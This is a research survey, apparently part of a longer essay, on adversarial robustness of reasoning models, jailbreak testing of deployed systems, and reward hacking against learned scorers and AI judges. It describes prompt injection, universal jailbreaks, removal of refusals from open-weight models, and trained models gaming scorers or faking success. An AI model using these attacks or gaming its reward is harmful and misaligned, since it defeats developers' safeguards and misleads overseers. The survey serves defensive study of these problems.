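A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more of them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether writing more steps makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where an attacker tried to force a particular wrong answer, such as 42. More reasoning usually reduced the attack's success rate towards zero. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers it.

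Longer reasoning didn't help much when an automated attacker rephrased harmful requests. The attacker could often find a wording that the model was arguably allowed to answer, and then even human reviewers disagreed about whether the reply broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't make up for a badly written one.

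The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

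At the highest level of reasoning, people needed twice as many attempts to break the model, but they could still do it. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the small differences between the middle levels may be due to chance. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, and one prompt meant to do this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models, varying the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35%, and kept a secret key about 80% of the time, up from 60%. As in the OpenAI study, refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

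These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made every type of attack more successful. On planted instructions, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%. Every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. If each token carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one failure in L tokens is

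1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For a risk of one in 10,000, this is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

The harm from a failure in a model's reasoning depends on the attacker's aim. A secret key is exposed if it appears in reasoning the attacker can read, but a planted instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model doesn't act on it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues note that some models use outside tools while they reason, so a failure can have consequences before the final answer.

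*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that such results are uneven because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its tests on models that read images, reasoning greatly improved robustness, but only in models that were already fairly robust. If this is right, reasoning adds to the benefit of adversarial training but can't replace it.

Reasoning also gave only partial protection in newer tests. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words.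 Adversarial inputs consistently lowered their accuracy across six datasets of text and image problems.

### Expert attacks on deployed systems

The best evidence of progress against jailbreaks comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The report describes tests in which experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different harmful requests. They measured how long it took to find one that made the system comply about as reliably as a similar model without safeguards.

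Researchers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but the time needed varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, it took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness and succeeded on 98% of requests, while the second required a new, complex method and succeeded on 89%.

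A 40-fold increase is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of progress. It comes from only two systems, however, and from one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. Other comparisons in the same report show how uneven the protection is:

| Target | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| One system, biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same system, other misuse | 10 minutes |
| Well-defended closed model | 5 hours |
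| Open-weight model | 20 minutes |

Models with published weights are especially hard to protect, because anyone running one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The AI Security Institute compared scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with success rates for attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

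Those defences include safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and quick fixes for newly found jailbreaks. The seven-hour result therefore describes the whole system, not just the language model. Some of the monitors are themselves classifiers, as in the Redwood experiment, so part of a text generator's measured robustness can come from a discriminative model, though the institute's times don't show how much.

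## Why the difference matters

Developers now use some models to score, train or filter others, so a weakness in one type of model can affect systems built with it. Research on adversarial robustness has also focused far more on image classifiers than on anything else, so developers have to decide how much of it applies to the systems they build.

### Applying classifier results to other systems

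The non-profit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a moderately resourced attacker can probably exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. Much of the evidence comes from image classification, which FAR.AI calls "a poor proxy" for the advanced AI it is worried about. Extending that evidence to other systems assumes that neural networks share a weakness regardless of their task or output.

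The inference works well if the conclusion is only that attacks exist. Small perturbations defeated undefended pose, segmentation and speech models as well as classifiers. KataGo, a program whose whole purpose is to beat opponents at Go, plays better than any human, but FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Searching more positions gave KataGo only partial protection. An early opponent lost once KataGo searched 32 positions, but a later one still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

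Standard attacks break undefended image classifiers almost every time but often miss failures in segmentation models and chatbots, so surviving them is weaker evidence that those models are robust. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that a useful check on the attacks also fails for chatbots. If a classifier seems to survive an attacker who can change the input without limit, the test must be faulty. Attacks on chatbots often fail without considerable manual effort even when the attacker can write any prompt, so a chatbot surviving such an attacker doesn't show that the test is faulty.

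Findings about how much robustness reduces ordinary performance may be the least safe to carry over from classifiers to generative models. FAR.AI illustrates this "robustness tax" with the ImageNet classifier that had the best certified robustness in 2022. It scored 84% on unaltered images, which ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. But Redwood's injury filter hardly affected the quality of the stories, and longer reasoning improved both robustness and ordinary performance. Those defences dealt with different threats, so they don't show that language models can be made robust in general without losing performance, but they suggest that the ImageNet figure is a poor estimate of the loss elsewhere.

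Robustness results for classifiers are most useful for tasks where a small change to the input doesn't change the correct answer and the attacker has a gradient that tracks the real error. Segmentation comes close to meeting both conditions once the attacker has a suitable loss, but chatbots don't.

A cautious developer can reasonably plan for attacks by assuming that every system is as fragile as a classifier, since these differences may mostly affect how easily researchers find failures. But this assumption doesn't help the developer choose between defences, and it can be wrong for a particular perturbation budget. For example, perturbations that ruined edits by latent diffusion models had almost no effect on pixel-space diffusion models.

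### Training against a scorer that makes mistakes

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training adjusts the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training will push the chatbot towards it. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without an outside attacker because training searches for whatever raises the score.

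FAR.AI argues that scorers will have exploitable errors, as other networks do, and that systems trained using these scorers will learn to exploit those errors. High accuracy in ordinary tests doesn't rule this out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such tests measure the scorer on answers like those in its training data, while optimisation moves the chatbot towards different answers.

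The danger depends on how the scorer is used in training. FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk as high when a system trains against a learned reward model, but low to medium when it imitates human examples, because it then has no score to exploit. Tools that only inspect the system also get a low-to-medium rating.

Current scorers have such errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average, the models scored the good answer higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model had at least one weak category, and in the worst case reported, a model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

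Models that judge images are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) altered images by at most 8/255 per pixel value and tested 11 ways of asking a model to rate an image's quality or safety. On the two open models attacked directly, the average score rose under all 11, with increases ranging from less than one point to more than 50 points out of 100. In the safety tests, unsafe images got higher safety ratings. The alterations also raised scores from larger models of the same families and from models built specifically to evaluate images.

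Wang and colleagues describe the transfer to commercial judges as robust, but GPT-5's average scores rose by less than one point. Random noise changed one open model's scores by about as much.

They also used the judge's weights to find the alterations, whereas a system in training usually receives only a score. *ScalePRM* (2025) shows that a score can be enough to find an exploit. Language models trained on mathematics problems learned to make the scorer grade something other than the assigned problem. Their training reward reached its maximum while their accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. This happened when the researchers set no rules for the answer format, so a simple rule could block that exploit. Other scoring schemes, however, led to different exploits.

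### Correcting the scorer with human feedback

Critics of FAR.AI's argument reply that a scorer only has to be right about the answers the system currently gives, not withstand every attack. If training finds an exploit, it will appear in those answers, people will mark them down, and developers can update the scorer. On this view, a less robust scorer needs more human labels, but larger models should need fewer because they learn more from each one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives this view some support because it attributes exploits in image generation partly to a generator that keeps changing while the scorer stays fixed.

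The disagreement is then about how many labels developers need. Suppose an exploit can combine any of 20 stylistic tricks. Developers need only 20 corrections if each one teaches the scorer to ignore one trick wherever it appears, but they need 2²⁰ − 1, or more than a million, if each one only teaches it to reject one exact combination. In the second case, developers might as well drop the scorer and have people rate the system directly.

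People who share FAR.AI's concern doubt that corrections will generalise well enough, because adversarial training has still left models vulnerable. The system may also find exploits faster than people can correct them. In FAR.AI's Go experiments, a new opponent learned to beat KataGo decisively in as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time. Against a hardened version it took 6%, which is 20 times as long but still a small fraction.

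The success of current chatbots supports the critics because it shows that the number of labels is manageable today. That could change if developers want systems to learn tasks that people can't do, because the training might take much longer and people would be worse at spotting exploits. People already miss some exploits. FAR.AI cites a system that learned in training to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

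Developers could get a better estimate by periodically returning the system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the corrected scorer. The scorer would then only have to stop the same exploit from working repeatedly. The extra training and labels would roughly measure how much work the scorer's weakness adds.

Some exploits would do little harm. In a hypothetical example from FAR.AI, a self-driving car gets 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing, and wrongly gets 3 for circling the block when road signs have certain stickers. An attacker with the right stickers could waste the passenger's time, but wouldn't make the car crash. FAR.AI is mainly worried that a capable system could learn harmful aims from a scorer that rewards them by mistake.

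### Scoring outputs by their likelihood

Developers already use a generative model to limit reward hacking. Reward models sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The system maximises its average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal probability of an answer is then proportional to

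original probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers is an exploit, and exploits score 10 points higher than all other answers. With a penalty weight of β = 1, exploits make up about 2% of answers after optimisation, but halving β to 0.5 raises their share to 99.8%. The more optimisation is applied, the rarer exploits must be in the original model for the penalty to work.

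A developer could use a generative model of acceptable outputs as a scorer or filter. A discriminative scorer learns what separates good answers from bad ones in its training data, so it may give a high score to an output unlike either. A generative model could reject that output as improbable.

The generative model would be safer only if it gave exploits a low probability, as it usually does with gibberish. In image generation, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking often occurs where the scorer is uncertain, and describes remedies that keep outputs close to real data. However, the likelihood models that Fetaya and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 gave blends of two photographs a higher probability than real photographs, and attackers got past several likelihood-based detectors.

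A likelihood filter would also work only if harmful outputs were clearly less probable than acceptable ones. Suppose medical advice contains a wrong dose to which the model assigns one-eighth the probability of the right one. The error lowers the log-likelihood by only 3 bits, while two correct answers with different wording could easily differ by 100 bits. A likelihood threshold would miss the wrong dose, much as image models failed to detect wrong labels. The filter would also have to accept good answers unlike any in its training data, or it would limit the system to what people have already written.

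Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a close comparison of the two designs. They started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. One scorer had an extra layer that output a number. The other calculated its score from likelihoods:

β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

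The likelihood scorer was usually less accurate on reworded or translated answers, but at least as accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues found that it relied more on the exact words. Raising its score for one answer could leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

The likelihood scorer could also recognize good answers without being able to produce them. In one test, the task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The scorer distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never generated a correct route.

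These experiments used natural changes in the data, not attacks. The score is also a ratio, so an answer can score well even if it is very improbable under both models. A filter that rejected improbable answers would behave differently.

*GRAM* (2025) uses "generative" to mean a language model that writes its verdict, not a model of acceptable outputs. It reports that generative scorers did better than discriminative ones on unfamiliar data, which seems to favour them, but worse on familiar data. Razin and colleagues found that a scorer based on the probability of answering "Yes" behaved much like the one with the extra layer. The judges that Wang and colleagues fooled were also generative in *GRAM*'s sense.

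This evidence is too limited to justify replacing discriminative scorers. The case for using them alongside generative ones is stronger, since an exploit would then have to get a high score from the discriminative model and a reasonable likelihood from the generative one. A direct test would train the same system against each design and against the combination, then have people judge the answers.

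### Object recognition as a test bed

One argument for continuing to work on image classifiers is that they pose a small version of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act as people intend. People can recognise a tortoise without being able to state the rule they use, so developers convey the rule through labelled examples. The resulting classifier agrees with people on most ordinary images, yet an attacker can cause an error by slightly changing almost any of them. Human values are also hard to state, and a system that learned them from examples could pass ordinary tests and still make similar errors. Object recognition should be the easier problem, since it has agreed answers and established benchmarks. If researchers can't solve it, they have less reason to expect success with values.

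The opposing view is that object recognition is a misleading model for other tasks because people agree on its correct answers. A perfect defence for classifiers wouldn't settle which chatbot replies count as harmful, and it might depend on a fixed limit on how much an attacker can change the input, which jailbreaks don't have.

Even so, the researchers who stress this difference want more clearly defined problems. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't make progress on limited problems have little hope of solving broader ones. They mention attacks restricted to a fixed-length prefix as a possible toy problem for language models. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one kind of harm at a time on models that anyone can inspect. The dispute is therefore partly about which well-defined problem to study.

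A dispute over a 2024 defence shows why clear definitions help. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan designed a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions as input and combines the predictions of several of its layers. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. When an attack altered a blank image so that the classifier would label it "cat", cat-like features appeared, which suggested that the classifier recognised objects somewhat as people do.

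Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used known techniques to reduce the defense's accuracy to 11%. They found that the defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused gradient masking. An earlier version of their attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found it, and they corrected the results. Each side could show the other's mistake because both accepted the same labels and the same limit of 8/255.
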